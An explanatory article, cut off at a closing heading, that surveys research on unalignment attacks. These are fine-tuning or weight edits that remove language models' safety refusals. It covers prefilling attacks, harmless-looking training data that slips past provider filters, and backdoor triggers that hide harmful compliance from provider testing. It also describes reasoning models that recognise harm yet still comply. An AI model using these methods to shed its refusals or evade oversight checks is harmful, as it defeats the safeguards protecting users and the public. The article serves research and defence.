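# Unalignment attacks on fine-tuned language models and the defences against them

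## What is an unalignment attack, and who can carry one out?

An unalignment attack is further training or direct editing of a language model that removes its safety alignment, the training that makes it refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. After a successful attack, the model answers plainly worded requests that it used to refuse. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of the refusals from OpenAI's chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, paying less than $0.20 to use OpenAI's own training service. Ordinary customers who use this kind of service to make a model better at their work can also weaken its refusals without meaning to.

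Much of the research since then concerns whether safety training affects the whole answer or mainly its first few words, and therefore how much of an answer a test or defence has to cover.

### How a model writes, and how training changes it

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it writes them one at a time. At each step it takes in the request and the part of the answer that already exists, gives every possible next token a probability, picks one and adds it to the answer. If x stands for the request and a₁ to aₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

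p(a | x) = p(a₁ | x) × p(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × p(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Each token a model generates becomes input for all the later ones, so an answer that opens with "I cannot" will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens by agreeing will probably go on to help.

Fine-tuning takes a model that already works and trains it further on a smaller set of examples, each of which pairs a request with the answer the trainer wants. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine its output. Qi and colleagues write the procedure as a search for the change in weights, Δθ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

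Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the original weights, uᵢ for the user's message in example i, aᵢ for the target answer, and sᵢ for the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation. The sum shrinks as the target answers become more probable. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over those tokens, and every token of a target answer affects how the weights change. The formula is the same whether the target is a refusal, a poem or instructions for a crime.

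Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's parameters. Adapter tuning, as Google Cloud calls it, takes less compute. It trains a relatively small number of parameters and combines the result with the original model. The best-known version is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Adapter tuning is enough for an attack. In *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, Cao, Cao and Chen (2023) trained only adapters on Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, and the share of harmful test questions it answered rose from 0% to 96.7%.

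Safety alignment uses the same methods. Developers train the model on example answers, including refusals, and then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shifts the model towards answers that people have rated highly. The most visible result is the refusal prefix, a stock opening such as "I cannot". *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025) explains that alignment trains a model to refrain from answering and does not remove what it knows, so the underlying knowledge mostly remains. Developers do not simply delete this knowledge because doing so could also damage useful abilities. *Language Model Unalignment* (Bhardwaj and Poria, 2023) gives an example from chemistry: a model that can explain how manufacturers make aspirin may also be able to explain how to make an illegal drug, and removing the second ability is likely to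 damage the first. An attacker therefore does not have to supply dangerous knowledge, only undo the model's habit of withholding it.

### The word "unalignment"

Bhardwaj and Poria introduced the term "unalignment" in October 2023 to describe a way of measuring how deep a model's refusals go. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and most earlier red-teaming of language models had worked on the wording of the request. Their "parametric red-teaming" changed the model's parameters instead. They reasoned that refusals are shallow if a little training breaks them. Training ChatGPT on a hundred examples, for under $2, made it answer about 88% of harmful questions. A month later, Cao and colleagues were using the verb "unalign" for a hostile act.

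"Unalignment" now also covers methods that involve no training. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compares fine-tuning on data that includes harmful examples with editing the weights directly. The edit stops the model from producing a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. On Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate from 98.4% to 24.9%, and editing lowered it to 9.9%. On Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning lowered it from 99.4% to 24.6%, and editing lowered it to 38.7%. Each method reduced refusals more than the other on three of the six models.

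Unlike an unalignment attack, a jailbreak leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The attacker has to word a request carefully to get a harmful answer, which isn't necessary with an unaligned model. Gong and colleagues use "misalignment" for roughly the same family of attacks as "unalignment", though they also include changes to the system prompt, which don't alter the parameters.

### How researchers measure success

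The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer under attack. Bhardwaj and Poria write it as n_h / n, where n_h is the number of harmful answers and n is the number of questions. Computing it requires a list of harmful requests and a judge, which is a model or rule that labels each answer as harmful or safe.

Qi and colleagues built the list of harmful requests now known as HEx-PHI, which many later studies use. They sorted the uses prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies into 11 categories, such as malware and fraud, and collected 30 requests for each, 330 in total. GPT-4 received the policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The main figure reported was the share of answers that scored 5. *DataShield* (2026), a method for finding risky fine-tuning data, still reports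 attack success rate (ASR) on this benchmark.

In Qi and colleagues' paper, the strongest attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the harmfulness rate from 1.8% (6 of 330 requests) to 91.8% (303 of 330). If the judge had given another 15 answers a score of 4, a study that also counted fours would report a rate of 96.4% (318 of 330) for the same model and the same answers.

For that reason, figures from different papers are not exactly comparable, even when they have the same name. *No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used 300 requests and counted every answer that its judge, GPT-4o, flagged. With 300 requests, an ASR near 50% has a 95% margin of error of nearly six percentage points in either direction. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 8.7% of the paper's requests before any attack, so a rate after an attack means little without the rate before. Judges also make mistakes,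 some of them systematic.

Attack success rate (ASR) measures whether a model complies with harmful requests more than how well it carries them out. Halloran's fine-tuned models refused far less than the originals, but they also invented more facts, and their performance on general tasks fell by an average of 13.4%, compared with 2.2% for the directly edited models. Two attacks with similar success rates can therefore produce models that differ greatly in how useful they are to a criminal.

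### A paying customer and a downloader

An attacker needs to change the model's weights, and there are two common ways to do this. A customer can pay a provider to train a closed model, or anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and train it on their own hardware.

The customer uploads a dataset, the provider runs the training on its own systems, and the customer gets access to the resulting model but never to its weights. The customer can change only a few settings. In Qi and colleagues' experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only one was the number of passes over the data. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* also lists the adapter size and a learning-rate multiplier. An attacker therefore has to rely almost entirely on the data, and training on it costs money. Kazdan and colleagues assume an attacker with at most 5,000 examples of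 up to 1,000 tokens each, partly because OpenAI was charging $25 per million training tokens at the time.

The provider keeps a good deal of control. It can screen the dataset, mix safety examples into it, test the finished model, retrain it, filter its answers while it is in use, or close the account. Some of these measures have large effects. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples into their 100 harmful ones, the rate of harmful answers after training fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still more than ten times the rate before fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues retrained an unaligned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 20 safety examples and reduced its attack success rate on one benchmark from 100% to 0%.

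But someone has to notice the problem before retraining the model, and both teams showed that an attacker might hide it by training in a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger. In Qi and colleagues' study, the backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 4.2% of plain requests and to 63.3% of the same requests with the trigger. A provider that tested only plain requests would have found the model almost as safe as the original.

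Someone who has downloaded the weights can use any data and any training method, edit the weights directly, delete the system prompt, and try again as often as they like without being monitored. Gong and colleagues conclude that the developer of an open-weight model can act only before release, for instance by filtering the pretraining data or trying to erase harmful knowledge. In their tests, erasure made the original model less harmful but did not withstand fine-tuning. Whether other pre-release measures work better is a separate question. Output filters don't help, because the downloader can leave them out.

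### Three kinds of training data

Qi and colleagues sorted fine-tuning data by how visible the danger is. Openly harmful data pairs harmful requests with harmful answers. Harmless-looking data contains nothing a reader would object to, but the attacker has chosen it to weaken safety, for example by training the model to take on an obedient character or to begin every answer by agreeing. Ordinary data comes from people with no bad intent, and training on it is called benign fine-tuning. The table gives the share of the 330 requests that received an answer with the highest harm score, before and after training.

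| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful, 100 examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Harmless-looking, 10 examples (best run) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Ordinary, the public Alpaca instruction set | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Ordinary data did much less damage than the other two kinds, but a customer training a school tutor could still end up with a model that answers a sixth or a third of harmful requests, and would have no reason to suspect it. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its earlier training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with its tendency to refuse. They also point out that the border between ordinary and harmless-looking data is not firm, because an attacker could search innocent datasets for the ones that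 do the most harm.

Attacks that use harmless-looking data matter because providers filter fine-tuning data for harmful content. In 2023 these filters were weak. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 21 of the 100 harmful answers in Qi and colleagues' dataset, and the fine-tuning service accepted the whole set. Better screening was possible, since GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples when used as a filter. By the time of Kazdan and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4o, OpenAI blocked their openly harmful dataset. An attacker whose data is blocked can disguise it so that a filter does not recognise it, or use no harmful data at all.

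A content filter can barely distinguish the second option from ordinary data. None of the tools that Qi and colleagues tried, including GPT-4, flagged any of their ten harmless-looking examples. Kazdan and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool over larger sets. It flagged 90% of the openly harmful examples, between 10% and 14% of the examples in three harmless-looking datasets, and 10% of the ordinary dataset from which they had built all three. A provider strict enough to reject the harmless-looking datasets at these rates would also turn away honest customers.

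Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data does not always unalign a model. On GPT-4o, two older attacks of this type had attack success rates (ASR) of 1.3% and 6%, below the original model's 8.6%. Kazdan and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI moderates fine-tuned models more strictly. Their new attack, whose data also passed the filter, reached 57%.

### Fine-tuning services in late 2026

In 2026, OpenAI began closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, which limits the customers who can use it for an attack. Since 7 May, organisations that had never used the platform cannot start. Since 2 July, organisations that have not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days cannot create new training jobs either. The remaining customers can create them until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base model, which for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini means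 14 January 2027.

Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Google Cloud offers supervised, preference and reinforcement tuning of its Gemini models, as well as fine-tuning of open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 (Google Cloud, *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*). Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform. In February it extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers (davevoutila, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026), and in May it made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available, with restricted access (Microsoft, 2026). Anthropic's Claude can also still be fine-tuned through Amazon Bedrock, according to the software vendor Tessl, though this is weaker evidence than a provider's own documentation.

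These companies describe different checks. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company assesses every finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many examples fail in any one category. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an undated page about GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, describes a screen of the data before training and a simulated conversation with the model afterwards. Google Cloud's overview of tuning mentions no safety check on the data or the tuned model, though one may exist. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that block harmful text in Gemini's output without changing how the model behaves.

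Both of Microsoft's checks screen for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. They do not screen for malware or fraud, which are among the categories where Qi and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning consistently did the most damage.

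## Why does safety training act mostly on the first words of an answer?

An answer that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can get most of its effect by changing the opening. Safety training also gives the model little practice at stopping an answer once it has started a harmful one. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) used the term "shallow alignment" for safety alignment that changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. The paper, which first appeared in June 2024, tested Llama-2 and the first Gemma models, which are now old. In 2026, researchers were still proposing rival explanations for its findings.

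### A few words can make a base model look safe

Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" on 96.7% of them. To find out how much these refusal prefixes matter, Qi, Panda and colleagues tested the base versions of both models, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training. They wrote the first words of a refusal and let the base model continue, a technique called prefilling. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

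| Opening written for the model | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Adding five words to the start of its answer made the Llama base model almost as safe as the chat version, which gave no harmful answers in this test. Nobody had taught the base model to refuse; it continued the sentence the way such sentences usually continue. The experiment doesn't establish that real safety training works like this, but it does show that a developer could get nearly all of the measured benefit just by making a few opening words more probable.

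### Comparing two models token by token

To see whether safety training takes the shortcut, one can compare an aligned model with its base model at each position in an answer. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities is from another. If P(v) is the probability that the aligned model gives to the next token v, and Q(v) is the base model's probability for the same token, then

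D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

where the sum runs over every token the model could write next. The value is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose there were only two possible next tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts to help. If the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the KL divergence is about 1.76. If the aligned model gives 0.6 and 0.4, and the base model gives 0.5 and 0.5, it is only about 0.02.

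To get harmful answers for this comparison, Qi, Panda and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the 330 HEx-PHI requests. They gave both models the same request and the first few tokens of the harmful answer, recorded each model's probabilities for the next token, and repeated this one token further along. For both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model's predictions were much like those of a model with no safety training.

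Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar decline in the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Its KL divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later, so a smaller difference remained. As Qi, Panda and colleagues point out, KL divergence measures the size of a difference and not its direction, so a model that had become more harmful at some position would also score high there. To tell whether a model has become safer, we have to look at what it writes.

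### How a low probability can mislead

An answer's probability is a product over its tokens, which is why a shallow change can look like a thorough one. For a harmful request x and a harmful answer h with the tokens h₁ to hₙ, we can separate the first token from the rest:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

Qi, Panda and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training sets the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never gives this answer when someone simply asks for it. But if the answer already begins with h₁, the model always produces the rest.

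The same conclusion holds for less extreme numbers. If training lowers the probability of the harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.8, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.4 to 0.0008, a five-hundredfold reduction. But anyone who can supply the first token still gets the rest with probability 0.8.

Prefilling an answer with harmful text directly tests whether safety training acts mostly on the first words. When Qi, Panda and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate (ASR) was 42.1%. It rose to 51.5% with 10 tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the protection therefore disappeared within the first few tokens. Some remained, which is why the definition of shallow alignment needs the word "mainly". Even with 40 harmful tokens in place, the chat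 model produced fewer harmful answers than the base model did with no prefilling (68.6%).

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its answers. Prefilling also has ordinary uses. According to the 2024 preprint, Anthropic was then offering it to Claude users as a way to steer answers. Some jailbreaks get the same effect indirectly, by searching for a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing. Qi, Panda and colleagues also attribute these jailbreaks to shallow alignment, but they don't claim that it explains every weakness of aligned models.

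### What ordinary training leaves out

Safety training acts mostly on the first words of an answer partly because the usual training methods rarely put the model partway through a harmful answer, which is where it fails. In supervised training, the model learns to copy answers that people write. People who mean to refuse naturally do so at once, so the model sees no examples of an answer that starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal.

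Reinforcement learning from human feedback has a similar gap for a different reason. The model learns from answers it writes itself. Early in training, some of its answers to harmful requests are harmful and get a low reward, which makes refusals more common. Once the model opens with a refusal nearly every time, what it would do after a harmful opening has almost no effect on its reward.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns this argument into a theorem. It concerns the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change in the weights that training calls for. Let hₜ now stand for the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. Young proves that position t contributes the following to the gradient of expected harm:

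Gₜ = E [ Cov( hₜ , ∇ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]

The covariance measures whether the choice of token yₜ is associated with a change in expected harm. If the model has written "I cannot" and is certain to go on to refuse, expected harm is zero whichever word comes next. The covariance is therefore also zero, and that position provides no training signal. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the last position that can still affect the outcome. Beyond it, the gradient of expected harm is exactly zero, however long training lasts.

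The proof holds only for answers whose opening determines whether they are harmful, and how often this is the case is an empirical question. A vague answer can become dangerous when it gets to the details. For such cases, Young has a weaker result, which is that the gradient at a position is small if the token there provides little information about the final harm. A language model also uses the same weights at every position, so training that changes the opening can unintentionally alter later predictions. Young therefore predicts that aligned models will differ somewhat from their base models late in an answer, but will be no more likely to switch to a refusal there. If so, the value of 0.5 in Llama-3.1-8B could be a side effect with no bearing on safety. Measuring the chance of a refusal at many positions in both the aligned model and its base model would settle this.

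Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to reinforcement learning, fits this argument less well. It trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the rejected answer is a complete harmful one, training also discourages its later tokens, though this effect may be weak in practice. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues cut the answers in preference datasets short at various points and trained models on the shortened versions. They concluded that the signal marking an answer as preferred often lies in its early tokens.

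### Autoregressive consistency

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers both supervised training and DPO. "Autoregressive" means writing token by token, and autoregressive consistency is the tendency to continue in the direction an answer has already taken. A model with this tendency tends to stay on topic in an essay, keep refusing once it has started to refuse, and continue a harmful answer once it has started one. On this account, training has little to correct in the later part of a refusal because the base model already predicts that part well.

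The argument starts from an idealised assumption. For every answer in the training data, whether a refusal or a harmful answer, and for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which the base model is almost certain of the next token:

p_base(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁ … yₜ) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each possible token. When one token already has a probability near 1, small changes to the logits barely change the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues show that the square of this sensitivity is at most 1 − p², where p is the probability of the expected token, which is less than 2ε under the assumption. The gradients at late positions are therefore also small, roughly proportional to √ε.

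One small training step therefore changes the late predictions very little. They remain nearly certain, though slightly less so than the base model's, so the same reasoning applies to the next step. The theorem extends this argument to K steps of gradient descent and concludes that the late predictions stay within a chosen distance ε₂ of the base model's.

It needs several further conditions. The influence of the weights on the late logits must stay below a constant C, the second derivatives of the late probabilities below a constant B, and the overall gradient below a constant G. The learning rate η, which sets the size of each step, has to satisfy

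η ≤ (√(ε + ε₂) − √ε) / (αKG), where α is the larger of C/√2 and √(B/2)

Such conditions are standard, but the last one is restrictive. Since K appears in the denominator, longer training requires smaller steps, and the total distance the weights can move has a fixed limit. If late predictions are to move by no more than 0.01, and the constant C also holds at the first token, then no probability at the first token can move by more than about 0.14, which is too little to turn a model that usually complies into one that nearly always refuses. For the theorem to describe real safety training, the opening tokens would have to be much more sensitive to the weights than the later ones. The proof also assumes that training fixes the opening, and explains only why the rest stays the same.

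Lyu and colleagues measured how certain base models are, using Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. They call this a "soft" version of the assumption and argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended language, where many different words could express the same thing.

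That is a fair point about language, but the proof depends on the probability of the exact token. At p = 0.99, the bound 1 − p² is about 0.02. At p = 0.5 it is 0.75, which is a weak limit on a quantity that can never exceed 1. In supervised training on refusals, the size of the push that a token gives to the logits lies between 1 − p and about 1.4 times that. With an average p of 0.5, the average late token pushes about half as hard as a token the model did not expect at all, and a long refusal contains hundreds of late tokens.

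The measurements support the claim that safety training acts more on the opening than on later positions, but not the theorem's claim that it has almost no effect at later positions. I think the basic idea still holds, because models do continue confidently in the prefilling experiments, but the theorem has yet to be tied to real models. Lyu and colleagues also reason that if models carry on in whatever direction they are going, inserting harmful text in the middle of a refusal should be able to derail it, and they test this.

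### Incomplete learning

Bach and colleagues attribute the stronger effect on the first words to the structure of training rather than to how predictable refusals are. They argue that the training signal weakens with position, so safety training only partly changes the model's preferences later in the answer. In their account, later tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes the gradient, while early tokens receive more of the training signal because they influence all the predictions that follow.

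The evidence is a count of "base-favoured" tokens, those to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. Harmful requests produced about 45 at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth position on, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless requests. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

These counts are hard to interpret. Probabilities add up to 1, so whenever two models differ, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. The count was highest at the opening, where safety training had its largest effect, although the theory treats the counted tokens as a sign that training fell short. Bach and colleagues attribute the early tokens to a conflict between the two models' preferences, which means the measure has different meanings at different positions. The comparison also paired the Llama-3.1 base model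 with the chat version of Llama-3, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

A second experiment is more persuasive. At each step of generation, Bach and colleagues lowered the score of every token that the base model favoured more than the safety-trained model did, in proportion to the gap. This exaggerates any difference safety training has made. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it cut the success rate of a four-token prefilling attack from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of general ability. Some effect of safety training must therefore persist after a harmful opening and still favour safer answers, since exaggerating it would not have helped otherwise.

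None of this shows that weak gradients are the cause. The paper's main analysis reports KL divergence and token counts, not gradients during safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues did measure gradients at each position, but during a fine-tuning attack. It's also unclear why late positions should be hard to train in general, since models learn to write long, coherent documents by the same method.

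The two explanations imply different gradients when a refusal follows a harmful opening. A base model gives this switch a low probability, so if Lyu and colleagues are right, it should produce a strong gradient even late in an answer. If position itself were the obstacle, the gradient there should be weak regardless of the text. Training on recovery examples, which contain this switch, changes the model's predictions later in the answer, and this favours the explanation from Lyu and colleagues.

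### Newer models, and models that reason first

Shallow alignment persists in models newer than Llama-2. In the tests by Bach and colleagues, prefilling succeeded least often on the oldest model, Llama-2-7B-Chat (23.0% of requests), and far more often on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct (85.9%), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (90.1%) and Qwen-3-8B (96.1%). Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine found in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) that recent open-weight models still tend to continue a harmful opening, and that some reasoning models resist better but none resists fully.

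Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so they have a chance to recognise a harmful request first, and this seems to help. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 models, found that reasoning consistently protected them when an attacker supplied the opening of the answer, but its benefit varied when the attack was in the request itself.

But a model can recognise harm while reasoning and still not refuse. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to predict whether the model was about to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and stayed high, at a level similar to that in well-aligned models, then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, including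 Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

When Yin and colleagues cut short the reasoning of the poorly aligned models, the drop became smaller and refusals became more common, so reasoning doesn't make every model safer. A model can detect the danger and still comply. Something similar happens in models that are already writing a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of harmfulness grow stronger as the text gets longer, even when the answer doesn't show them.

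Reasoning can also change where safety training acts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request, commits to a decision and then replies. The KL divergence between the trained and untrained versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. The change was no longer concentrated in the first few tokens, but the reply still largely followed from the earlier decision. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), by contrast, a reasoning model trained for safety stayed far from its base model on safety data, throughout both its reasoning and its final answer, but close to it on general data.

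*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which tested training in stages, gives the clearest sign that later positions can change in a safe direction. It measured the drop in log probability of each token of an unsafe answer, rather than KL divergence. Between positions 20 and 100, the drop averaged 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with staged training. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less probable with the baseline and about 8,000 times less probable with staged training. The staged models also withstood prefilling better. Young expected that safety training would need a different objective to reach deeper into the answer, but these results suggest that how developers organise the training may matter as well.

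## What does fine-tuning change when a model stops refusing?

Fine-tuning changes the first words of an answer sooner and more strongly than the rest. The model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests mostly remain distinct, at least after benign fine-tuning, but this distinction leads to a refusal less reliably.

### The first few training steps

When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, six training steps (single updates of the weights) undid most of what safety training had achieved. The model's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

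To see which part of the answer drove those updates, they split the sum that fine-tuning minimises into each token's share, its loss:

ℓₜ = −log p(aₜ | x, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

An aligned model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability, which means a high loss when it is trained on that answer. A token with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of about 6.9, compared with about 0.7 for a token with a probability of 0.5. During fine-tuning on harmful data, both the loss and the gradient were therefore much larger over the first few tokens than later. The model's predictions also moved furthest from the aligned model's at those positions. Because refusal in a shallowly aligned model depends on these same few tokens, an attack needs little fine-tuning.

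Gradients followed the same pattern when the training data were harmless. The attack success rate was 22.1% after ten steps on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, and 13.6% after ten steps on a set of database queries. Training for more than 600 steps raised the rates only to 25.5% and 14.9%, so both reached over 85% of their final value in the first ten steps.

Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that the cause is a mismatch in style. Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while these datasets go straight to the answer. Training corrects the opening sharply, which may also affect the refusal prefixes that occupy the same positions. This fits another of their experiments, in which making the first ten steps gentler cut the final ASR from 23.4% to 3.8% on Samsum and from 15.4% to 3.3% on the database queries. The same change didn't help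 against the harmful examples (88.9% without it, 89.4% with it). Some accidental damage may therefore come from an abrupt start to training, but deliberate attacks don't depend on one.

These measurements show where the output changes, and they led to a defence that constrains the early tokens, but they don't show what has changed inside the model. The model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less often. Both can produce the same attack success rate, but a developer would have to restore the distinction in the first case and its link to refusal in the second.

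### A probe that stays fixed

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on harmless data and examined the 138 resulting models.

As a model reads a conversation, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A probe turns a hidden state h into a single score:

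s = w · h + b

Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low. Cao, Lyu and colleagues fitted a probe for each layer of each aligned model, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. They then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned models, with 288 new requests of each kind. A frozen probe tests whether information about harmfulness is still there in the same form as before fine-tuning, whereas a new probe fitted to each fine-tuned model would show only that it was there in some form.

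They read the hidden states at two positions. The first is the last token of the request, by which point the model has processed everything the user asked. The second is the last token of the chat template, the formatting tokens that chat software wraps around each request. It comes a few tokens later, immediately before the answer, and the model computes the answer's first token from its hidden state.

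Aligned models tend to refuse harmless requests that look harmful. In an experiment on these models, a probe applied just before the answer flagged between 47% and 83% of such requests as harmful, compared with between 1% and 6% when it was applied at the end of the request. This suggests that the later position reflects the model's inclination to refuse, while the earlier one is closer to what the request asks for.

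Two measures summarise the results. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It depends only on the ranking, and a model can keep the ranking while the two groups move closer together. To capture that, the paper also uses the separation

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

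and reports how much of the aligned model's d′ each fine-tuned model retains.

### Which harmless datasets weakened refusals

Three of the five training sets (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) contained general instructions and answers. The other two each covered a single task, either maths word problems (GSM8K) or medical exam questions (MedQA). Cao, Lyu and colleagues counted refusal as weakened when compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models.

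The general instruction datasets caused nearly all the weakening of refusals. Across 21 adapter-tuning runs per dataset on the seven standard models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21, Dolly in 18, Code-Alpaca in 15 and MedQA in none. GSM8K weakened them only in OLMo-2-13B, where compliance with harmful requests rose by 23 to 35 percentage points, so a dataset that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than adapter tuning did. After it, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B complied with between 41% and 84% of harmful requests, up from 0.7% and 3.1% respectively.

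Compliance with harmful requests also varied with the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. The team repeated every run with three seeds. For adapter runs on the same model and data, compliance typically differed by 5 percentage points between seeds, and by as much as 26. Qwen3-14B trained on Code-Alpaca complied with 10.1%, 13.2% or 35.8% of harmful requests. With full fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B trained on Dolly ranged from 53.5% to 84.4%. A provider that tests one run and later retrains on the same data can't assume the first result still holds.

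Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, examined whether a few unusual examples cause the loss of safety. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%. Earlier work had attributed the damage to examples whose gradients conflict with safety training, but fine-tuning on the 100 examples with the least conflict still produced an ASR of 52.7%. The choice of examples affects how severe the damage is, but damage occurs even without an unlucky choice.

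The paper describes this as selective damage to safety, but that description fits its Qwen model better than its Llama model. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qwen2.5-7B lost less than five points on MMLU, while its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Adapter tuning on 100 examples left Llama's ASR at 2.4%, but 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%.

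Benign fine-tuning can also remove the reasoning that helps some models recognise a harmful request. In a separate test by Cao, Lyu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B completed its chain of thought for 249 of 288 harmful requests before fine-tuning. After training on the general instruction sets, it did so in at most 50 of 676 test answers.

### What survived and what changed

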